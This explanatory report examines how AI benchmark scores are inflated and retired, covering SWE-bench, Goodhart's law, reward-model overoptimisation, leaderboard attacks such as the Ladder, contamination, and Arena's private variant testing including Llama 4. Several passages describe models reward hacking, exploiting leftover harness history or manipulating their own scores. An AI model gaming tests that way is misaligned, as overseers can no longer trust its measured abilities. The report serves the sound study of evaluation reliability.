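# How AI evaluation metrics are gamed, and who decides when to retire them

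## What is an AI evaluation metric, and what does it mean to game or retire one?

An AI evaluation metric is a number people use to judge an AI system. It may be the share of test questions the system answers correctly, a rating computed from users' votes, or the amount of computation used in training. Developers quote these numbers when they announce a model, and customers, investors and regulators rely on them because few can examine the model themselves. Gaming a metric means raising the number without improving what it is meant to indicate, and retiring one means no longer relying on it.

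A metric is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of something harder to measure. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives the everyday examples of using clicks to measure what a website's readers like and arrests to measure crime in a city. It also describes a study that searched medical records for the best predictors of a future stroke. Several of the strongest, such as a benign breast lump or a colonoscopy, made no sense as risk factors. The records captured a stroke only if the patient had gone to a doctor, received the right tests and left with a billing code for stroke, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care.

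### From one coding task to a percentage

A single published score can contain several substitutions of this kind. One example is SWE-bench, for years the standard test of whether AI can repair real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Users of a program report a bug or request a feature in a post (an "issue"), and a developer answers with a proposed change to the code (a "pull request"). The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that turned at least one automated test from failing to passing. Each became a task.

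The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the project's code from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It must produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. Treating the final score as a measure of programming skill relies on two unsafe assumptions, that the issue contains what a programmer would need to know and that bug reports from a dozen Python projects resemble programming in general. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) reports that some of the original tasks were unsolvable because the issue left out necessary details or the tests were misleading. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) recounts that researchers have since built versions for Java and for issues that include images because the original covered so little of either.

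A harness is the software that gives the model the task and any tools and collects its answer. The models of 2023 could not read a whole codebase, so Jimenez and Yang's harness picked out files by keyword search. With this harness, Claude 2, the best performer, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It resolved 4.8% of the same tasks when the harness supplied exactly the files that the human developer had edited. Newer harnesses let a model work as an agent that searches the code and runs commands. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, treats an agent's score as the joint result of model and harness. Anyone who credits the whole score to the model assumes that the harness neither limited it nor gave it undue help.

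The grader then decides whether the answer is correct. In SWE-bench, the grader is a program that applies the model's patch to the old code, adds the tests that the human developer wrote, and runs them. "Fail-to-pass" tests, which failed before the human fix and passed after it, check whether the problem is gone. Other tests, a median of 51 per task, check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. If any test fails, the whole attempt fails, so a partial fix scores the same as an invalid patch, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out.

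This step relies on the assumption that code which passes the tests solves the problem. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) found that, on average across the systems it examined, about 68% of passing patches had not resolved the issue. Graders also reject correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and used a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

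The last step is to divide the number of resolved tasks by the total and publish the percentage. Readers tend to take this percentage as the chance that the model will succeed at a new task, which assumes that the old tasks are a fair sample. Statisticians at NIST, the US standards agency, use a separate term, "generalized accuracy", for performance beyond the particular questions in a test. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that they warn it may differ from accuracy on the test itself.

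Scores also depend on chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task and the attempts are independent. In three attempts, it has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of succeeding at least once and about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding every time. Both numbers describe the same model, so a developer who publishes only one has made a choice about what matters. One success may be enough for a tool that proposes solutions to an expert, but not for an agent that deals with customers. Researchers at Princeton University have urged NIST to treat reliability as a goal of evaluation in its own right.

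### Benchmarks, leaderboards and held-out data

SWE-bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. A leaderboard ranks systems by their benchmark scores, usually on a public web page.

Comparison is fair only if the tasks are new to every system. Held-out test data are tasks that developers keep out of training so that the score reflects ability and not memory. Jimenez and colleagues trained two models themselves, using 19,000 examples from 37 projects that were not in the benchmark. They could not control the training of other companies' models, which may have included the same GitHub pages. Contamination is a model's exposure to test questions or answers, in training or during the test. As a partial check for it, the team compared results on tasks from before and after 2023. Most models did about equally well on both. GPT-4 did better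 on the older tasks, though the team could afford to run it on only a quarter of the benchmark.

Keeping test data secret gives stronger protection against gaming. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Even if nobody cheats, a benchmark can become saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates good models from better ones. By January 2026, leading models were passing more than 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned set of 500 of the original SWE-bench tasks. Anthropic notes that at that stage only the hardest tasks remain, so a large gain in ability can appear as a small rise in the score.

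### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement about the failure of metrics comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by steering some measure of the money supply, and each chose the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships with income had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart's law*, an encyclopedia entry written decades later, he called this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

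The more familiar wording of Goodhart's law, commonly quoted under his name, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She wrote it in 1997 in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper about audits of British universities. She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who wrote about the history of accountability in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* and stated the law there in 1996 as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

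The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from evaluations of social programmes. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's remark. Campbell's law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on an achievement test. An outside evaluator found that the contractors had taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. The scores no longer measured how much the pupils had learned, and the pupils received less education.

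Goodhart's entry also makes a point that the short versions leave out. An authority that has set a target often wants to show that it has been met, so it may ignore manipulation by the people it regulates. The law therefore applies to the authority too. Proxies fail under pressure for different reasons, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies these and gives the mathematics.

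### What people decide with the scores

People have an incentive to game AI metrics because important decisions depend on the scores. Developers test a new version before releasing it, and the results can clear or delay the release. Some leading AI companies have safety policies that require them to add safeguards if a model scores high enough on a test of dangerous abilities, which gives them a reason to prefer a low score. Regulators want definite thresholds, and *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, describes evaluations that certify safety and legal compliance before a system goes into use.

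Buyers depend on scores too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. Anthropic says a company with good tests of its own can assess a new model and switch to it within days, while one without them faces weeks of checking.

Investment in AI has followed benchmark results for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a US defence agency's 1987 speech-recognition benchmark, on which the most advanced AI did no better than simple statistical methods. The result helped cause a long period of little funding. In 2012 a neural network far outscored its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures, and interest and funding returned.

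Retiring a metric is rarely neutral. The developer at the top of the leaderboard loses a result it can advertise, and a regulator whose rule refers to the test may find that nobody can apply the rule anymore.

### Honest improvement, accidental inflation and gaming

A score can rise because the model has become better at what the test is meant to measure. Evaluators can recognise this real improvement because it carries over to new tasks of the same kind.

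A score can also be too high by accident, without anyone setting out to mislead. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the recorded history of earlier attempts, which the test harness had failed to clear. According to Issues in Science and Technology, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data inadvertently included several standard benchmarks.

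Gaming is deliberate when someone knows that a score will overstate how good the system is and raises it anyway. The essay's main example is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. An AI developer could do the same. But a model can also learn to exploit a test without any instruction from its developer, and then it is less clear that the gaming is deliberate. Getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend, without doing the task, is usually called reward hacking.

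The line between gaming a metric and legitimately doing well on it is not always clear. Campbell noted that educators were still debating whether it was acceptable to tutor pupils on similar questions from other tests, and training a model on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark raises much the same question. An unexpected solution is also not always cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. The score alone doesn't show which of these has happened. Anthropic's rule is to distrust a score until someone has studied the test in detail and read some of the transcripts, the full records of what the model did.

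### Repair, replacement and retirement

Evaluators who find a fault in a metric can repair it, which means keeping the metric and correcting its tasks, grader or harness. OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified this way, by having three professional developers vet each task and removing the defective ones. Scores from before and after a repair are not comparable. On CORE-Bench, for example, the jump from 42% to 95% came from changes in the measurement, while the model stayed the same.

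Replacing a metric means using a new one for the same purpose. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5. It then realised that its short coding tests could not detect improvements on longer, more complex work, and built a new set.

Retirement is the decision to stop relying on a metric, whether or not a replacement exists. Evaluators can drop only some of a metric's tasks, or stop using the metric for one purpose and keep it for another. Anthropic describes tests of new abilities that "graduate" once models pass nearly all of them. These tests no longer measure progress, but developers keep running them to catch new versions that have become worse. SWE-bench was repaired and has since been retired.

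Most such decisions have been improvised. Researchers and policy writers have proposed ways to settle them beforehand, such as regular independent reviews, or a sunset clause, under which a metric lapses on a set date unless someone shows again that it is valid. This report uses "renegotiation protocol" to mean any procedure, agreed in advance, for revising, replacing or retiring a metric and for resolving disputes about it. The field has no standard procedure under that name, and is still working out how to run the tests themselves. NIST wrote in January 2026 that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge", and the best-practice document that the international government network NAAIMES (2026) issued in July doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or how to interpret its results.

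## Why does a good proxy stop working when it is optimised?

Optimising a proxy means choosing or changing systems to raise its value, for example by training a model on the score or keeping the best-scoring of several versions. This can make a proxy that used to track quality well track it badly. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind this, all of which can affect the same metric: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

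### Four ways to break the link

Suppose a developer tests twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. That version is probably better than average, but it probably also had good luck. This is the regressional mechanism. The score can be written as M = V + e, where V is true quality and e is error independent of V, both measured from their averages. If both follow the normal bell curve, and V has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1 and e a variance of s², the expected quality behind a score of m is m/(1 + s²). This is because quality accounts for 1 part in 1 + s² of the variation in scores, and on average for the same share of any one high score. For a score of 3, the expected quality is 1.5 if s² = 1, but only 0.75 if s² = 3.

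Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a slightly more general version of this formula and point out that expected quality keeps rising with the score. Error of this kind makes the winner look better than it is, but the top scorer is still the best choice. Averaging four independent runs would cut an error variance of 3 to 0.75, and an average score of 3 would then imply a quality of about 1.7. Repeating the test doesn't remove errors that affect every run in the same way, such as those caused by a wrong answer key.

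The formula also depends on extreme errors being rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study models that maximise an imperfect reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the errors have "light tails" (very large errors are extremely rare), relaxing the penalty can make the model as good as one likes. If the errors have heavy tails, some models can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the original. The reward models the team measured seemed to have light tails. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that optimisation stays useful when true quality has heavier tails than the error.

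In the extremal mechanism, optimisation pushes systems into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the model will keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping.

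*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical case, in which a model answers a question in one of three ways:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Anyone who checked the proxy on ordinary answers would approve of it, because it ranks A above B and C hardly ever appears. The average quality of a single answer is 0.74. If the developer draws four answers each time and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, average quality rises to 0.84, because A usually beats B. With 100 draws, C appears 87% of the time and wins whenever it appears, so average quality falls to 0.47.

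In the causal mechanism, someone raises the proxy by a route that doesn't affect the goal. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so starts giving marks for questions. Students then ask more questions, including some that get in the way of learning. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a case in which a prompt change raised a model's score for the quality of its stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had imitated the right wording but was no more precise at finding defects.

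The adversarial mechanism needs a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a story, which may be a legend, that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Similarly, a regulator who approves AI models based on a published test gives developers a reason to train for that test. The model itself can be the second party if it is capable enough to manipulate its own score. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak for this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

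The right remedy depends on which mechanism is at work. Manheim recommends secrecy, random selection among metrics, using several metrics together, and choosing the metric after the fact. Secrecy makes it harder for people to adapt to a test, but it also makes the test somewhat less transparent and fair, and it does not reduce noise.

### Optimising against a learned reward

Developers often train language models to earn high scores from a reward model, and Gao and colleagues measured what happens when this training goes too far. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

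They used two methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. The team used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each method had moved the model. Each answer has one probability under the optimised model and another under the original. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, taken over the optimised model's answers, and the distance d is its square root. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows very slowly as n increases.

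The gain in gold score, R, followed a different curve for each method:

- Best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. In the best-of-n curve, a is the initial gain per unit of distance, and b sets how quickly the gain wears off. To illustrate with round numbers, if a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gain is 0.9 at d = 1 and 2.1 at d = 3, and it peaks at 2.5 when d = a/(2b) = 5. Further optimisation then reduces the gain until it is back to zero at d = 10, where the model is no better than when it started, although the proxy score has kept rising. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers per question to reach d = 5. The team's largest experiment used 60,000, which gives a d of about 3.2. They had chosen the formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results of the larger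 experiment.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal mechanism, since regression alone would never make true quality fall. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

The curves are averages over many questions, and the results for a single question can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the chosen answer with 10 draws was a sponge. With 100, it was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a lower gold score. With 30,000, it was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. The gold model was itself a stand-in for human judgement, so these experiments could not detect errors it shared with the proxies.

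The experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, and researchers have since tested how far the results extend. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is still uncertain. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation decreases when developers repeatedly retrain the reward model, but that the improvement levels off after about three rounds.

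True quality does not always rise and then fall as a proxy is optimised. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for best-of-n and similar methods, under some technical conditions, true quality changes direction at most once. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a simple case with no decline, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant and so ranks every output correctly even though every score is wrong.

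The amount of human feedback also limits the gain from optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL divergence, where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. When data is the limiting factor, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this square root by only about 40%. They conclude that developers should let a model move further from the original only in proportion to log M. Their preference data also came from a model, and they have yet to test the law on human preferences.

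Accuracy can start to fall very early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a legal-reasoning model through its training. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The distance d was still below 0.1. After training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples was 43 percentage points lower than before training, and the answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon. We therefore can't assume that a distance that is safe for one model and proxy is safe for another.

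### Leaving out what matters

A proxy can be free of noise and still leave out something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this case mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They treat the state of the world as a list of attributes, and a person's utility (a number for how good the state is) rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. A machine receives a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and it increases its score on that proxy indefinitely.

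"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100, so the best possible result is 5 for each, a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, the system shifts all resources to those two. They rise to about 7.1 each while diversity and well-being fall to zero, and total utility drops to about 14.1.

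One of their theorems generalises this result by showing that, if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Their main theorem gives the conditions for an unlimited loss. Optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility down to any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This guarantee holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at or above that level is "compact". Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or below that level. Diminishing returns on every attribute can satisfy this condition.

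These conditions limit what the theorem implies for real metrics. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness and beauty, in which a machine maximises happiness alone. If both start at 2, total utility rises from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below zero. If both start at 3, the machine reaches the same end point, so total utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail in those cases too. The harm from optimising an AI benchmark therefore depends on how far the developer can sacrifice qualities the test doesn't measure. For example, a coding test that checks only whether a program works does not stop the developer from sacrificing readability.

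Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that repeatedly updating the proxy can prevent the loss. At regular intervals, the person checks the current state and gives the machine a new proxy, made up of the attributes for which an extra unit of resources would add the most utility. As long as the state has changed only a little since the last update, any gain on the proxy also raises utility. This guarantee requires a machine that wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the updates, and doesn't interfere with them. It no longer holds once the next-best attribute outside the proxy would add as much utility per unit of resources as those in it. If the machine may waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

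This is a theoretical argument for revising metrics on a schedule. But the person in the model knows the true value of every attribute, including those outside the proxy. Evaluators usually rely on a proxy because they lack that knowledge.

### How repeated use wears out a test set

Even a test with flawless questions can become unreliable if people reuse it too often. The risk is small if all the models were built before anyone saw a score. For k models and n randomly chosen questions, the chance that any score differs from the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 1,000 models and 4,000 questions, there is a 95% chance that every score is within 3.6 percentage points of the true accuracy.

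This bound no longer applies once people use earlier scores to design later models, because the later models then depend on the particular questions in the test. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) compares how much data is needed in each case. When analysts fix all their queries in advance, the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. When each query can depend on earlier answers, and the organiser reports plain averages, it can grow in proportion to the number of queries. Adding random noise to each answer reduces this to roughly the square root of that number.

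*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that exploits this feedback and requires no skill. In a contest with yes-or-no questions, an attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by taking the majority answer to each question. On a leaderboard with 4,000 questions, the size used in the paper's simulation, an attacker who makes 1,000 random submissions should reach a score of about 61%, though the combined entry would still be right only half the time on new questions. This error of about 11 points is three times the limit for models fixed in advance, and it grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), where k is now the number of submissions.

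Their remedy, the Ladder, withholds most of the feedback. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. This limits the error in the best score to the order of (log k/n)^(1/3), however the participant uses the feedback. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises this bound by about 26%, while √(k/n) grows more than thirtyfold. No method can reduce the error below the order of (log k/n)^(1/2). However, the Ladder doesn't give an accurate score for every submission, and a participant with many accounts can weaken it. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

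Dwork, Feldman and colleagues propose a similar defence in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Analysts work freely on the training data but can consult the held-out data only through a program. The program only confirms a result that is about the same on both datasets, and otherwise releases the held-out result with added noise.

All these bounds assume that the answers stay secret and the questions are a random sample of the tasks people care about. SWE-bench meets neither condition, because its tasks and solutions come from public web pages. Contamination can inflate its scores even if nobody looks at a leaderboard.

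### Why rankings can outlast scores

Test sets have often lasted better than worst-case theory suggests. Blum and Hardt analysed 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, in which 200 teams predicted the quality of photos. Kaggle had computed the public leaderboard from 3,600 photos and kept another 8,400 for the final ranking. Scores on the two sets differed by no more than chance would explain, and recomputing the rankings with the Ladder barely changed them.

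ImageNet, the picture-classification benchmark, provides evidence from much longer use. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones. The team concluded that the drop occurred because the new images were slightly harder, not because the old test set had been reused for years.

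Moritz Hardt has studied why benchmarks drove progress despite their faults, according to Quanta Magazine. *The Ladder*, his paper with Blum, suggests one reason. Researchers who use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best, and ignore small fluctuations, are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

Some evidence conflicts with this. Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2014 that Kaggle contests frequently showed significant overfitting, meaning that entries did worse on fresh data than on the leaderboard. A ranking can also stay the same on fresh data without being very informative. In the photo contest, only two of the next nine entries differed significantly from the leader after a correction for multiple comparisons. Both the photo contest and the ImageNet study also concern classifiers. A ranking holds up when the error is similar for every model, and there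 is less reason to expect similar errors if some developers have trained on the test material and others have not.

### What the theory can say about retirement

None of these results gives a date or a score at which to retire a metric. The best-of-n curve peaks at a/(2b), but estimating a and b requires some measure of true quality. The method that Khalaf and colleagues propose for finding the peak also needs examples with both proxy and true scores. An evaluator who wants to know whether a benchmark has passed its peak therefore needs a second, more trustworthy measurement for at least a sample of models. The theory of test reuse is easier to apply, because an organiser knows the number of questions and can set a submission limit before a contest begins. However, its bounds describe the worst case, and the photo contest shows that a test can remain sound well after the bounds stop guaranteeing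 it.

The answer also depends on what the metric is for. In the regression example with s² = 3, the higher-scoring of two models is still more likely to be the better one, but a score of 3 overstates quality by a factor of four. The same test could therefore be good enough for choosing between models but not for certifying that one of them meets a safety standard. Evaluators cannot determine from theory how much error is acceptable for either purpose, or whether replacing the test would be worthwhile. They have to judge that from practical signs of decay and the consequences of a wrong decision.

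## How do developers raise scores without making better models?

Developers can raise a score by training on the test questions, practising for the test's format, submitting many versions and publishing the best, adjusting the harness, or choosing which results to report. Some of these practices are legitimate, and some can happen unintentionally.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, where many benchmarks are published. A test question can enter the training data from the benchmark's own page, a copy in someone's code, or a forum where people discuss the answer. A developer can also add test questions on purpose, or have another model paraphrase them to make the copying harder to spot. Even the cleaned benchmark SWE-bench Verified turned out to be contaminated.

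Leaked test answers can inflate a multiple-choice score far more than a score for long proofs or programs, because a model can easily memorise a single letter. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* finds that written-out solutions become exponentially harder to memorise as they get longer. Further training on fresh data also weakens the effect of a leak.

Someone who has the training data can search it for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The team looked for identical passages, then for near-duplicates, then for tasks with the same meaning in different words. The last step matters because a paraphrase shares few exact phrases with the original. But a check like this applies only to the data it covers, and a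 developer who starts from another company's model usually can't search that model's training data.

Outsiders have to infer contamination from the scores. They can compare results on older and newer questions, as the SWE-bench team did, or write a new test, as the ImageNet team did. Neither method is conclusive, because the new questions may be harder.

### Practising for the type of test

Developers can also raise a model's score on a test without training it on any of the test's questions. For example, they might add question-and-answer exercises to the training data, or choose the mix of data that gives the best benchmark results. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task". They don't consider it malpractice, but they show that it can make comparisons between models misleading.

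They tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. To separate the benefit of newer training methods from that of more computation, they fitted this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computation. This estimate accounts for the accuracy of random guessing and the point at which models start to do better than guessing.

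The team then trained every model on the same extra data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose remaining lead was small and not statistically significant. The team also reproduced the original gap by giving extra training to only some of the older models, and removed it again by training all of them.

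The newer models could instead have memorised MMLU's answers, so the team looked at two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, on which the newer models had no apparent advantage. When the team rewrote these in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models did better. Greater skill at answering multiple-choice questions would explain this, while memorisation would not.

That skill is real and can be useful, but the higher score isn't evidence of broader knowledge or better reasoning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest giving all models the same practice before comparing them. This takes computation and suitable practice material, which some developers may not share.

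### Submitting many versions and keeping the best

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, is a website that ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength πᵢ so that model i beats model j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). On the usual scale for the resulting scores, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

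In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data from about 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that Arena let companies test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels without having to publish the results. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 of these versions on the main leaderboard and Google had 10, while academic labs had none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the study grew out of a complaint about how often Arena showed Cohere's model to voters.

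Private testing can raise a score through the regressional mechanism even if all the variants are equally good. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of 27 independent scores will on average be about two standard deviations above the true level. For a model that wins half its contests, the standard deviation is roughly 350/√n points, where n is the number of votes. At Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes per variant, the standard deviation is about 11 points, so the highest of the 27 scores would be about 22 points too high. With 3,000 votes each, it would be about 13 points too high.

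Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the scores' error margins overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. But a company that can discard the lower score benefits from that noise, even when the models are identical.

The paper's larger estimates come from a simulation and are less reliable. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, but its main text gives about 50 points for 20. These figures imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points in the variants' scores, so they can't both come from the same assumptions. Arena objected that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points that the calculation above gives for 50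 equally good variants.

Real variants also differ in quality, which makes selecting the best one more valuable. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably not all luck. Arena argued that it is good to help developers find their best model, which is true to the extent that winning Arena votes corresponds to being useful elsewhere. But rivals who submit only one version still rank lower than they would under equal conditions.

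The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. Arena said it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. Yet in the same reply it promised to state explicitly, in a future version of the rules, that every provider may test multiple variants. The rules therefore disclosed private testing in general, but companies that didn't ask may not have known they could submit many versions at once.

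### Access to the questions

More variants also give a company more data, because it sees the questions users ask its models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data on the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had received 29.7% combined. Arena objected that the team had put the share for open models at 8.8% when it was 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the paper's number, which is 8.9%, covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

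Arena's questions change constantly, which should make them hard to train for. However, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from the site, and on MMLU:

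| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. Arena objected that ArenaHard is judged by a language model, not people, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena rankings, but it may not hold for models trained on this kind of data, for the same reason that a reward model can fail on answers unlike those it was trained on. The experiment shows that training on Arena data helps with Arena-style questions, but not how many points it adds on the live leaderboard.

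### The Llama 4 submission

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, gave the model an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place, but attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers then found in Meta's documentation that this version was optimised for conversation and was not the one the public could download.

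Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. It fell from second place to fifth when Arena applied "style control", a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting. Arena then tested the public version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder cautions that score differences between models were often small.

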